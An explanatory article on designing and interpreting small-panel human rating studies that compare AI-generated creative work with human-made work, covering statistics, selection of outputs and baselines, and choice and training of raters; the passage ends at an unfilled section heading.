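# Small-panel human rating studies of generated work: design, averaging and what the results support

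## What a small-panel rating study is

A small-panel rating study is an experiment in which a few people score the output of a generative model (a program that produces text, images, music or other works on request) together with comparable works made by people. The researchers then compare the average scores of the two groups of works. If the averages are close, they may conclude that the model is on par with humans. Such studies cover short stories, admissions essays, chess puzzles and music. The panel of raters usually has between three and about twenty members, and three is common. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent computational-linguistics papers in which people judged longer machine-written texts. Among the papers that reported these numbers, the medians were three raters and 170 judged samples.

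### The procedure

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) shows the usual steps. The team had trained a model to compose puzzles and wanted to know whether strong players would find them creative. They first collected works, which are the individual things that raters score. They took ten puzzles from each of four sources. Two sources contained the model's puzzles, one set picked automatically by a program and the other from a booklet that experienced players had helped to select. The other two contained human-made puzzles, one set composed for chess books and the other extracted by the website Lichess from games people have played online. The human-made puzzles served as reference works, whose scores can be compared with those of the generated works. Without them an average of 2.5 out of 3 would mean little, because each panel has its own idea of what deserves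 a 3.

Next, researchers blind the raters by removing signs of the source, such as an author's name, a watermark or a file format that only the model uses. A rater who knows that a machine wrote a story may let that influence the score. Researchers then shuffle the items, which is called mixed presentation. Feng and colleagues, for example, put all forty puzzles in random order. If the raters had seen all the generated puzzles before the human ones, any tiredness or change of standard along the way would have looked like a difference between sources.

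Then the panel scores the works. Eight chess experts rated the puzzles from 0 (poor) to 3 (perfect) on five criteria: realism, difficulty, creativity, fun and counter-intuitiveness. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) describes the five-point scale as a common choice for text. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) lists several alternatives for stories, including side-by-side comparison, ranking and yes-or-no tests. In one study it describes, ten creative writers applied fourteen such tests to 48 stories. The raters need not be experts. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), Li, Hu and colleagues had non-expert judges score stories for creativity. When every rater scores every work, the study has a crossed design.

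The last step is to average the ratings. The chess experts' average creativity ratings were 2.48 for the booklet puzzles, 2.39 for the book puzzles, 2.10 for the automatically picked puzzles and 1.70 for the Lichess puzzles. Feng and colleagues concluded that generated puzzles had surpassed human-composed ones in certain aspects. The booklet puzzles led the book puzzles by 0.34 points on fun but by only 0.09 on creativity, which may not be a real lead.

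Some studies are much smaller. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes one of 65 comic stories about single combat between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, a character of the novelist John Kennedy Toole. Twelve models wrote 60 of them, people wrote 5, and two raters scored each story on ten criteria.

### Why researchers ask people

A program can't check whether a story is original the way it can check a sum or test code. For a long time researchers instead measured how closely a generated text resembled one that a person had written for the same task. The best-known measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the word sequences that the two texts share. This is tolerable for translation, where good answers tend to look alike, but two excellent stories on the same theme may share hardly a phrase, so one would score low when compared with the other. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) say in *Repairing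 the Cracked Foundation* that comparison with a reference text becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended.

The newer alternative is to have another AI model judge the work. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation and found AI judges in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the years they covered. The AI judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but on fluency and coherence the typical correlation was about 0.4 or lower, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Those figures come from papers published up to 2025, and current judges may well do better. Still, "people find these stories as original as human ones" is a claim about people, so a researcher who relies on an AI judge has to ask some people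 and show that its scores match theirs.

### An invented example

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model's stories are as original as those by human writers. It collects 30 generated and 30 human-written short stories, removes anything that identifies their source, and shuffles them. Five raters each read all 60 stories and score each for originality in whole points from 1 to 5. That makes 300 scores, 150 for each source. The generated stories average 3.4 and the human-written stories 3.5.

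The invented study seems at first to support the claim that its model is "on par with human writers". The two averages differ by a tenth of a point, and they would be equal if fifteen of the 150 scores for generated stories had been one point higher. Similar claims are easy to find. *Text Generation*, a survey by Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), states in passing in its introduction that language models produce texts "on par with human writing". Whether the invented study shows parity depends on how far its two averages can be trusted, and judging that requires a few statistical terms.

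### The statistical terms

The mean is the ordinary average. The 150 scores for generated stories add up to 510, and 510 divided by 150 is 3.4.

The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their mean. Averaging the five raters' scores for each generated story gives 30 numbers. If these have a standard deviation of 0.6 and follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the stories have averages within 0.6 of the mean, between 2.8 and 4.0, and about 95% have averages within 1.2 of it.

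Published tables do not always make clear which values a standard deviation describes. Feng and colleagues report the creativity of the Lichess puzzles as 1.70 ± 0.20 and call the second figure a standard deviation. If the experts scored in whole points, 0.20 is too small to be the spread of the single scores. Whole numbers that average 1.7 have the smallest spread when 70% of them are 2 and the rest are 1, and even then their standard deviation is 0.46. The 0.20 would then have to be the spread of a set of averages, which vary less than single scores.

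The standard error concerns the mean itself: how much would it move if the team repeated the study with a fresh sample? Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, gives the usual formula,

standard error = standard deviation / √n,

where n is the size of the sample. With 30 stories and a standard deviation of 0.6 the result is 0.6 / 5.48, or about 0.11. The standard deviation stays roughly the same however many stories the team collects, while the standard error shrinks as n grows. Since the standard error is the smaller number, Habibzadeh notes, many authors report it to make their data look less variable than they are.

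The 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the mean to two above it. For the generated stories that is 3.18 to 3.62, and for the human-made stories it is 3.28 to 3.72 if their standard deviation is the same. The 95% means that if researchers computed such intervals in many studies, and the assumptions held each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. The calculation does not show that the true mean has a 95% chance of lying between 3.18 and 3.62.

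When researchers compare two means, the p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as theirs if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions of the calculation were true. The null hypothesis is usually that there is no real difference. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) gives a made-up example with memory scores for ten people aged 65 and ten aged 75. The younger group averages 39.5 and the older 34.5, with standard deviations of about 11. The difference of 5 is 1.02 times its standard error of 4.9, which gives a p-value of 0.323. If age made no difference, nearly a third of studies this size would still show a gap of five points or more in one direction or the other.

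By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. The memory study's p-value is well above that, but this does not show that the two age groups are equal. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a large p-value only means the data are not unusual under the null hypothesis, and that the same data may be just as compatible with many other hypotheses. The interpretation of 3.4 against 3.5 will depend on this point.

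People often get these definitions wrong, including people who teach them. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians, and found misreadings in every group. A common mistake is to read the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In rating studies of generated text, the more frequent problem is that most papers report only averages. Mei and colleagues found that only 9% of the papers they examined reported any statistical measure.

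### Why the scores vary

The formula for the standard error treats the spread of scores as one lump. In a rating study the spread has four separate causes, and they do different things to a comparison. Here are the averages that the five raters in the invented study gave:

| Rater | Generated stories | Human-made stories | Both together | Source gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.75 | +0.3 |
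| B | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.15 | +0.1 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.55 | −0.1 |
| D | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.95 | −0.3 |
| E | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.85 | −0.5 |
| Panel | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.45 | −0.1 |

Some stories are more original than others, whoever wrote them, so another thirty from the same model would have a somewhat different average. Such differences between works can be too small to detect. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, a blind-listening experiment with 18 pieces of music, estimated the variation between pieces at zero after accounting for how each piece was made, who the listeners thought had made it and how sure they were.

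Raters differ in severity. Rater D averages 2.95 over all the stories and rater E 3.85. Such differences can affect scores considerably. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), where reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent at work, the two-week period of the recording explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. The reviewers differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on plain events, such as whether the video froze. Originality is also a matter of degree. A crossed design, in which every rater scores every story, removes most of the problem because rater D marks both kinds of story low, which leaves the difference between the two averages unaffected. If D had read only generated stories and E only human ones, the model would have appeared far worse than it does in the table.

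**Differing source gaps.** A rater's source gap is that rater's average for generated works minus the same rater's average for reference works. Rater A prefers the generated stories by 0.3, and rater E prefers the human ones by 0.5. The panel's gap of −0.1 is an average over five raters who disagree even on which source is better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) gives a real example on a different question. Admissions officers at a university rated how likely it was that an AI wrote each essay in a set of 50 human and 50 AI-written essays. Most gave the AI essays higher likelihood ratings, but one officer rated nearly every essay 2, whoever had written it. A crossed design does not remove this kind of variation. The standard error of 0.11 does not include it either, because it assumes new stories but the same five raters. Adding raters would average the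 variation out, but adding stories would not.

**Leftover noise.** Even a rater with known habits is unpredictable on a particular story. Suppose that one generated story averages 3.7 across the panel, 0.3 above the mean for its source, and that rater D gives it a 2. The score breaks down as follows:

2.0 = 3.4 (mean for generated stories) + 0.3 (this story) − 0.5 (D's severity) − 0.1 (D's source gap) − 1.1 (leftover).

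The source gap contributes −0.1 because D's gap of −0.3 is 0.2 below the panel's, and half of that difference is assigned to each source. The other terms predict a score of 3.1, and the remaining −1.1 is specific to D and this story.

Some of that leftover may be chance, if D was tired or hovered between 2 and 3, and some may be taste. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025) reports that the three chess experts who reviewed the booklet of generated puzzles rarely agreed on which were the most compelling, and only one puzzle won praise from all three. These were experts' considered judgments, so "noise" is a poor description of their disagreement. With one score per rater per story, the team cannot tell whether D has a settled dislike of a story or scored it low by chance. To find out, it would have to ask D to score the same story again.

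## Choosing the generated and human-made works

The standard error formula treats the 30 stories on each side as a random sample from a larger collection, and a parity claim can apply only to those collections. The team in the invented study therefore has to decide which collection each set of stories represents before anyone rates them.

Suppose the team gives its model 30 different prompts (written instructions), leaves the settings at their defaults and keeps the first story from each. It commissions the human-made stories from 30 freelance writers, who choose their own subjects, and limits all the stories to 1,000 words. The findings then apply only to this model, run this way on similar prompts, and to freelancers working to this brief. A title that referred to "human writers" in general would overstate the findings.

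### Prompts, settings and the number of outputs

The same model can be rated better or worse than the same people depending on how researchers run it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt, with the source hidden, and chose the better one. When the 28 writers acted as readers (never of their own work), they chose the AI excerpt for writing quality about a quarter of the time.

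The researchers next fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making one model per author. The same 28 people then chose the AI excerpt about 58% of the time. Part of the change may come from dropping the other two models. The narrower list of authors can't explain the change, because readers picked the AI excerpt more often after the extra training than before for 24 of the 30 authors.

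Most studies only prompt the model, and then small decisions matter. *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model available when the study began, with the award-winning novelist Patricio Pron. Both wrote synopses of about 600 words for the same 60 imaginary film titles. The team set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, to 1 because higher values had sometimes produced ungrammatical text in trial runs. They chose not to refine their prompt because they considered careful prompting a collaboration between person and machine, and they accept that other prompts might have produced better texts.

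Using an unrefined prompt is defensible, though people who want a good story from a model usually refine their prompts. A team that refines its prompt should do so on premises it won't use in the study. If it tries twenty prompts on the study's own premises and keeps the one whose stories look best, it has in effect picked its outputs.

Stories generated from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so 30 stories from three prompts cover much less of what a model can do than 30 stories from 30 prompts. The number of comparisons can overstate this coverage. Chakrabarty and colleagues had 90 pairs of excerpts in their second round but only 30 generated excerpts, because they paired each one with three human excerpts.

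### The cost of picking the best

Many people who use a model ask it several times and keep the answer they like. Researchers who do the same raise the model's average rating, and they can calculate by how much.

Suppose the originality of a model's answers to one prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.55 points on the five-point scale. The best of ten answers would then lie, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A team that always picked the best of ten would therefore add 1.54 × 0.55, or about 0.85 points, to the model's average.

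Suppose one person picks the best of ten stories, and that person's scores have a reliability of 0.30, meaning that only 30% of the variance in them reflects real differences between stories and the rest is taste and chance. The real differences have a standard deviation of 0.55 points, so their variance is 0.55², or about 0.30. If that is 30% of the total, the picker's scores have a variance of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 1 point. The picker will then score the favourite of the ten about 1.54 points above average. Only 30% of that lead, or about 0.46 points, reflects a real difference.

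| Answers per prompt | Gain from keeping the truly best | Gain from keeping one rater's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.56 |

In the invented study, the human-made stories lead by 0.1. If one member of the team had generated two stories per prompt and kept the better one, the expected gain of 0.17 would have been enough to put the model ahead. If the model's 3.4 had come from stories that one person had each picked as the best of ten, its first answers would have averaged only about 2.94.

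Picking the generated works is fine if the paper includes the selection in its claim. "Stories that an editor chose from ten attempts are on par with those of freelance writers" is an interesting claim, perhaps more useful than one about first attempts. It becomes misleading if the paper leaves out the editor. Feng and colleagues separated the two cases in their chess study, and the booklet puzzles scored 0.38 points higher for creativity than the puzzles that a program had picked. Human selection is the obvious explanation, though the two sets may have differed in other ways.

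Human-made works are often selected too. Writers choose which stories to publish, and editors usually choose among those, so comparing published stories with a model's first attempts favors the human writers, while comparing a model's best of ten with the only draft a student had time to write favors the model. The fairest approach is to apply the same rule to both sides, for example by letting each writer, human or model, submit two stories and having the same person choose between them.

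### Which humans

Feng and colleagues' results also show how much the choice of reference works matters. The automatically picked puzzles were rated more creative than the human-made set from Lichess but less creative than the one from chess books. With only one of these human sets, the team would have reported either a clear win or a clear loss.

*Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) compared a story by Alberto Moravia, one of the best-known Italian novelists of the twentieth century, with two stories by ChatGPT-4o. Moravia's story was published in 1954, and the prompts for the other two were meant to emulate its plot and style. Twenty volunteers, recruited at a public library in the small Italian town of Mortara, read the three complete stories without knowing that AI was involved and rated how much they liked each one from 0 to 10. Two volunteers did not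 rate all three stories, which left 18.

In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) collected 200 stories. They asked German undergraduates to each write a story on a computer, in at most 400 words, that was "as entertaining as possible" about a given character, such as a creative saleswoman. The students had 50 minutes and received course credit. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, received the same 100 prompts without the sentences about time. Each of 380 online readers then rated one randomly assigned story from 1 to 7 on measures including transportation, which is how far a reader felt drawn into the world of the story.

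| Study and measure | Human-made | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell, liking (0–10) | 6.83 | 7.33 and 7.42 |
| Appel and colleagues, novelty (1–7) | 3.99 | 4.08 |
| Appel and colleagues, enjoyment (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appel and colleagues, appreciation (1–7) | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Appel and colleagues, transportation (1–7) | 4.90 | 4.65 |

Only the difference in transportation was statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the researchers attributed it to the students' more frequent use of personal pronouns, especially "I" and "me".

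Farrell concludes that readers may prefer AI-generated stories in Italian to those by established authors, but calls this tentative because there were so few texts. Even a tentative conclusion seems too strong to me, because only one of the stories was written by a human.

 

With only one human-made work, nobody can calculate how far the human average would move if another story took its place. The standard deviation of 1.71 that Farrell reports for Moravia's story measures how much readers differed over that story. Farrell chose it because it was short and predates machine translation and generative AI, and a different story by Moravia might have scored 8 or 5. With only three works, the effect of the source also can't be separated from the effects of other differences between them. Moravia's story was the longest, at 1,807 words, and some readers found it wordy. The shortest, at 1,331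 words, got the highest average.

The two generated stories were also chosen selectively. Farrell explains in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (2026) that they were the ones translation students had most often mistaken for human work in an earlier experiment with seven stories. That suits a study of detection, where the hardest cases are the interesting ones, but it could bias a study of preference. Farrell suspects that readers like what seems human to them. If so, these two were probably among the more likeable generated stories, and that alone could produce a lead of half a point on a 0 to 10 scale.

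The study by Appel and colleagues avoids most of these problems. It used 100 topics and 100 authors, so no single odd story can determine the result, and the researchers kept one ChatGPT story per prompt. But the human writers were students from one degree programme, with no particular training in fiction and no reward for writing well, and the model, GPT-3.5, is several generations old. The result supports a conclusion about very short German stories by that model and by undergraduates who had 50 minutes to write. The researchers note that professional authors might fare differently.

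The writers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues had much better conditions, earning $75 for each excerpt with no time limit. The researchers argue that such writers can stand in for expert writers in general, since many prize-winning novelists hold the same degree. Marco and colleagues deliberately chose a more accomplished writer, the novelist Pron. They compared their contest to the chess matches between the computer Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and argued that matching average writers is much easier than matching the best. Their expert judges gave Pron's synopses an average of 1.94 out of 3 for creativity, roughly double the model's score. Pron is a sample of one, as in Farrell's study, but by choosing a champion they were making a narrower claim, about how the model compares with him and not with writers on average.

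Researchers also need to check that the human-made works were not made with AI. Appel and colleagues disconnected the students' computers from the internet and watched for smartphones. Farrell used a story from 1954, which predates chatbots. The risk is greatest with crowd workers, who do small online tasks without supervision and have an incentive to let a chatbot write the story because they are paid by the task. Chakrabarty and colleagues faced this problem even with their online readers, who had to explain their choices in a few sentences. They ran the explanations through an AI detector and excluded anyone who had used a model to write them.

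### What matching removes

If the human stories were about war and the generated ones about holidays, a difference in scores might come from the subject, so researchers match the two sets on topic, length and format. Appel and colleagues gave students and ChatGPT the same prompts, but the students' stories still averaged 406 words and ChatGPT's 318. Readers felt more drawn into the students' stories. They also felt slightly more drawn into longer stories (a correlation of 0.11), but length did not significantly account for the difference between the two sets.

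Matching works on topic has a drawback when raters judge originality, because finding a subject is part of being original. *Pron vs Prompt* tests this directly. Pron and GPT-4 each supplied 30 of the 60 titles, and each wrote for all of them. GPT-4's texts scored higher on every measure when the title was Pron's, by 57% for originality of style and by 45% for suitability for an anthology. Pron's texts scored about the same with either set of titles. He told the researchers that he disliked GPT-4's titles and tried to take them in completely different directions. Marco and colleagues conclude that whoever supplies even a title is to some extent a co-author.

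Some studies give the model much more than a title. Marco and colleagues criticise an earlier study for having models write new stories from GPT-4's summaries of published ones. The same objection applies to Farrell's prompts, which followed Moravia's plot, and to a quiz that the *New York Times* ran in March 2026, in which readers compared five human passages with versions by Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Problems with AI prose*, a blog post about the quiz, Claude was given each human passage and wrote its own version. A revised version of the paper by Chakrabarty and colleagues reports that more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI text. This is good evidence that the model can rewrite a strong passage in a way that many people like, but not that it would have produced the scene without the human passage.

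The alternative is to let each side choose its own subjects, as the invented team does. Topic then adds to the variation between stories, so the team needs more stories for the same precision, but the scores cover the whole task. Marco and colleagues took half the titles from each side, a good compromise that let them measure how much the titles mattered.

Matching on length can also remove a real difference. FlowingData (2026), a website about data and statistics, said that the short, isolated passages in the *Times* quiz don't require sustained coherence, and guessed that longer ones would favour human writers for now. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend their 450-word limit by arguing that an excerpt of that length is enough to show a writer's voice and style. They also say that models at the time could not keep a narrative coherent over thousands of words. The limit therefore excluded a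 task at which the models were known to be weak, so the result does not extend to novels.

### Works the model may have seen

Famous reference works create a further problem because they were probably in the model's training data. The model may reproduce phrases or ideas from them, so a panel that rates its output as original is partly rating the human source. Raters may also recognise a famous work and so know its source even when the researchers have hidden it. *AI or Humans?* (2026), another blog post about the *Times* quiz, notes that Claude had chosen the human passages itself and that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them at once.

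Chakrabarty and colleagues based each writing task on a real excerpt by the author in question and, to guard against copying, kept those excerpts out of the extra training. They then compared each generated excerpt with the original using a version of ROUGE, which measures shared word sequences and gives identical texts a score of 1. The scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.23, which rules out wholesale copying of the original, but the measure would miss a borrowed plot or image. Using newly commissioned works, or works that appeared after the model's training data ends, avoids the risk of copying. However, new commissions can themselves change a result. In machine translation, for example, a new human translation may score quite differently from the one that came with the test.

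### Guidance on human baselines

A human baseline is the human result that researchers compare with a model's. Researchers often report very little about how they obtained it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the human participants. Changing the time allowed is one of the easiest ways to raise or lower human scores, so most of these baselines are hard to interpret.

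*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks researchers to report the number of people in their human baseline, those people's qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for statistics on their performance, the resources they could use, and any difference between their test and the model's. Researchers who have no human baseline should explain why. The list applies to rating studies with little change, except that "resources" has to include time, pay and the exact brief, and the report also has to give the model's version, prompts and settings, the number of outputs and the rule for choosing among them.

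*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets, deliberately omits a human baseline. The paper argues that a human pass rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, and that there is no standard for any of these. The benchmark instead grades the spreadsheets against fixed requirements, such as correct results and the conventions that professionals learn.

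The argument is sound for spreadsheets, but a study that rates stories can't rely on it, because no fixed requirement defines an original story. Researchers can instead compare the model with more than one group of people, as Feng and colleagues did with their two sets of human-made puzzles. If the invented team added 30 stories from published collections to its 30 from freelancers, it could report how the model compares with each group, and readers could see how much the result depends on the choice of group.

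## Choosing the raters

The team in the invented study now has 60 stories and needs five people to read them. The readers' average scores will reflect their own taste and, at best, that of people like them, so before looking for readers, the team has to decide whose opinion it wants.

### The candidates

Domain experts are the natural choice when a criterion takes knowledge to apply, as originality does. A reader who knows few short stories can't tell a fresh plot from a stock one. But experts are scarce and expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained writers $75 for every ten pairs of excerpts they compared for quality, and paid general readers recruited online about $15 an hour.

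Experienced amateurs, such as club chess players or members of a reading group, know the field reasonably well and are easier to find than professionals. They suit criteria that require some knowledge but no professional training.

To find out whether people will like the works, a study should draw its raters from the intended audience. If a publisher wants to sell a model's stories to commuters, commuters should rate them, whatever critics think. Farrell's volunteers from the public library come close to such a panel. Audience members can say whether a story felt new to them, which is a weaker claim than saying it was original.

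A team can recruit hundreds of crowd workers quickly through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, which makes crowd workers attractive for claims about the general public. But they are paid by the task, so those who skim earn more per hour than those who read carefully.

The cheapest raters are the researchers themselves or their colleagues. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), five volunteers from the researchers' lab scored images, outreach messages and acronyms, with three raters per task, to check an AI judge's scores. Colleagues understand the criteria and work carefully. But they often know what result the team hopes for, and they may have read so much of the model's output that they recognise its style. They are useful for testing the instructions, but a parity claim based on their scores is hard to believe.

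### Expertise and the verdict

Studies of AI writing have reached opposite conclusions, and the type of rater may be one reason. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno listed six earlier studies by who wrote the human texts and who judged them. They also reanalysed the scores from several of these studies and worked out how often the raters had favoured the generated texts:

| Generated works | Human makers | Raters | Verdict on the generated works | Raters favoured them |
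|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses, small model | Average writers | Ordinary readers | Better | 58% |
| Poems | Famous poets | Ordinary readers | Better | – |
| Comic stories, twelve models | Writing students | Writing students | About equal | 23% |
| Short stories | Average writers | A language model | Equal | – |
| Film synopses, GPT-4 | Patricio Pron | Literary experts | Worse | 13% |
| Short stories, three models | Professional writers | Literary experts | Worse | 2% |

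The 23% for the comic stories is consistent with the "about equal" verdict because the percentage covers all twelve models, including some weak ones, while the verdict refers to the best commercial models.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno suspected that the readers wanted different things. They collected five datasets containing 1,471 stories scored by 101 people, and used a program to measure 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a classifier to predict which of two stories that reader had scored higher, and calculated which features most affected its predictions. They sorted the resulting 101 profiles of taste into two groups by similarity, without using information about who was an expert.

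Most of the ordinary readers fell into one group, which gave the most weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. Most of the critics and professional writers fell into the other, which gave more weight to variety of theme, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and mood. The literature students were split between the two. One group could therefore like a story that the other disliked, even if both rated it carefully.

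I think the evidence for this is suggestive but weaker than it looks, because the datasets differed in their stories as well as their readers. The critics who judged Pron's synopses saw only texts by Pron and GPT-4. They mostly preferred Pron's, so any feature that distinguished his prose from GPT-4's would have appeared to be one that critics value. Ordinary readers compared a small model with average writers, while one group of experts compared older chatbots with stories from *The New Yorker*. The researchers note that their data are observational and that their division into experts and non-experts is approximate.

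### Two groups reading the same pairs

A better test gives trained writers and general readers the same works, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did. They recruited 28 trained writers and, through Prolific, 516 college-educated general readers. Three trained writers and about twenty general readers judged each pair of excerpts on writing quality, and the same number of each judged which excerpt came closer to the style of the author both were imitating.

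The paper gives the results as odds ratios: the odds that a reader chose the AI excerpt, divided by the odds that the reader chose the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability *p*, the odds ratio is (*p* / (1 − *p*))². The trained writers' odds ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore means that they chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. Converted in this way, the results are:

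| How often readers chose the AI excerpt | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

The general readers preferred the AI excerpts for quality even without fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning they preferred them by a wider margin than the trained writers did.

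In a related report, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons that the 28 writers and 131 lay judges gave for such choices. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a text was easier to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno found a similar division using a quite different method, and the agreement makes their two profiles more believable.

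In that report, the experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases under prompting, which seems a stronger preference than the 73% implied by the table. The voting method could explain the gap without any difference in opinion. Chakrabarty and Dhillon settled each pair by a majority vote of three experts, which exaggerates a lead. If three readers each independently choose the human excerpt 73.5% of the time, the majority will choose it 82.7% of the time.

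The trained writers may not have been neutral raters. They wrote the human excerpts and may have preferred prose by people with the same training. That can't fully explain their choices, because they also favoured the fine-tuned model. They were much less likely to choose a prompted excerpt when an AI-detection program rated it as machine-written, while the general readers did not mind such excerpts. The writers may have recognised these excerpts as machine-written, or they may have disliked the clichés common in machine-written text.

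### What a mixed panel hides

If a researcher had given each prompted pair to one trained writer and three general readers, the panel would have chosen the AI excerpt for quality about half the time (49.5%), because trained writers chose it 27% of the time and general readers 57%. A researcher who reported only this overall result might have announced parity, although neither group was evenly divided. With three trained writers and one general reader, the figure would have been about 35%, and the researcher would have reported a clear preference for the human writing.

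The same thing could be happening in the invented study. Suppose raters A, B and C read short stories for pleasure, and D and E are fiction editors. The readers' source gaps are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, which average +0.1, and the editors' are −0.3 and −0.5, which average −0.4. The panel's gap of −0.1 then combines the readers' slight preference for the generated stories with the editors' clear preference for the human ones. Three readers and two editors are too few to establish this, but the team should at least report the two groups separately.

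For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) deliberately recruited a mixed panel of 115 volunteers, including professors, students and people with no connection to universities. The volunteers rated 100 human stories from an online forum and 100 stories by five recent models on eleven criteria. The average creativity rating was 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the generated ones. Only two criteria showed a statistically significant difference, both in favour of the models. Volunteers rated fewer than four stories each on average, and each story received about 2.2 ratings, so the data are unlikely to show whether the professors and the others agreed.

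The volunteers could read the stories in English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so many raters probably read those stories in a model's wording. This could easily have made the human and generated stories look more alike. Raters need to be able to read the works in their original language, unless the study is about translation.

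A mixed panel is reasonable if the researchers plan to compare its groups and recruit enough people in each. Otherwise, choosing one kind of rater and naming it in the claim is better. "Regular readers of short stories rated the two sources about equally" is a narrower claim than "people can't tell the difference in quality", but it is one a study can support. Professional and untrained raters have also disagreed about machine translation, so the problem extends beyond fiction.

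### Recruiting and preparing the panel

A study's report should say where the team found its raters, what they knew about the field and how much it paid them. Calling them "experts" is not enough, because the word could describe a chess grandmaster, a student on a writing course or a professor of literature who has never written a story. The team should also ask about raters' experience with AI, because someone who uses a chatbot every day may recognise patterns in its output.

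Before scoring starts, raters need to learn how to use the scale. They can calibrate by scoring a few stories that are not part of the study and comparing their scores, so that one person's 3 is not another's 5. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of feedback on student essays, two English tutors attended a short online session about the procedure and then scored the essays separately.

Short training has limited effects. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowd workers to say whether a person or a model had written a text. When the model was GPT-3, the workers were right 49.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers then trained new groups of workers in three ways. Written advice raised accuracy to 52%, pairs of human and generated texts to 53%, and practice examples with explanations to 55%. Only the last improvement was statistically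 significant.

The examples did change what the workers paid attention to. In samples of their comments, the share about form, such as grammar and style, fell from 47% to 33%, and the share about content rose from 25% to 50%. GPT-3 is an old model, and spotting machine text is a different task from judging quality. Still, raters who score originality should focus on a story's content rather than its spelling, and showing them a few examples is an easy way to encourage that.

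Calibrating until all five raters give the same scores may teach them the team's own taste. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), a test built around the judgments of professional creatives, treats differences over mood or artistic direction as information rather than error. It is sensible to calibrate what the numbers mean and let the raters disagree about the stories. The practice stories should also come from both sources, without labels, because a set of weak machine examples would teach raters to expect weak machine stories.

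After training, raters should work alone and not discuss the stories until everyone has finished. If D tells E that a story is derivative, E's low score is partly D's opinion counted a second time. The scores will agree more closely, and the team will overestimate how much evidence it has.

Fatigue is easy to underestimate. The tutors in the essay study each scored 60 essays of 194 to 310 words in one day, or roughly 15,000 words. The invented study also has 60 texts, but its stories can be up to 1,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, a rater could spend four hours just reading them. Five or six sessions on different days would be much better than one long afternoon. Chakrabarty and colleagues divided the work into batches of ten pairs, so a batch rated for quality had at most about 9,000 words.

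### Checking raters and excluding them

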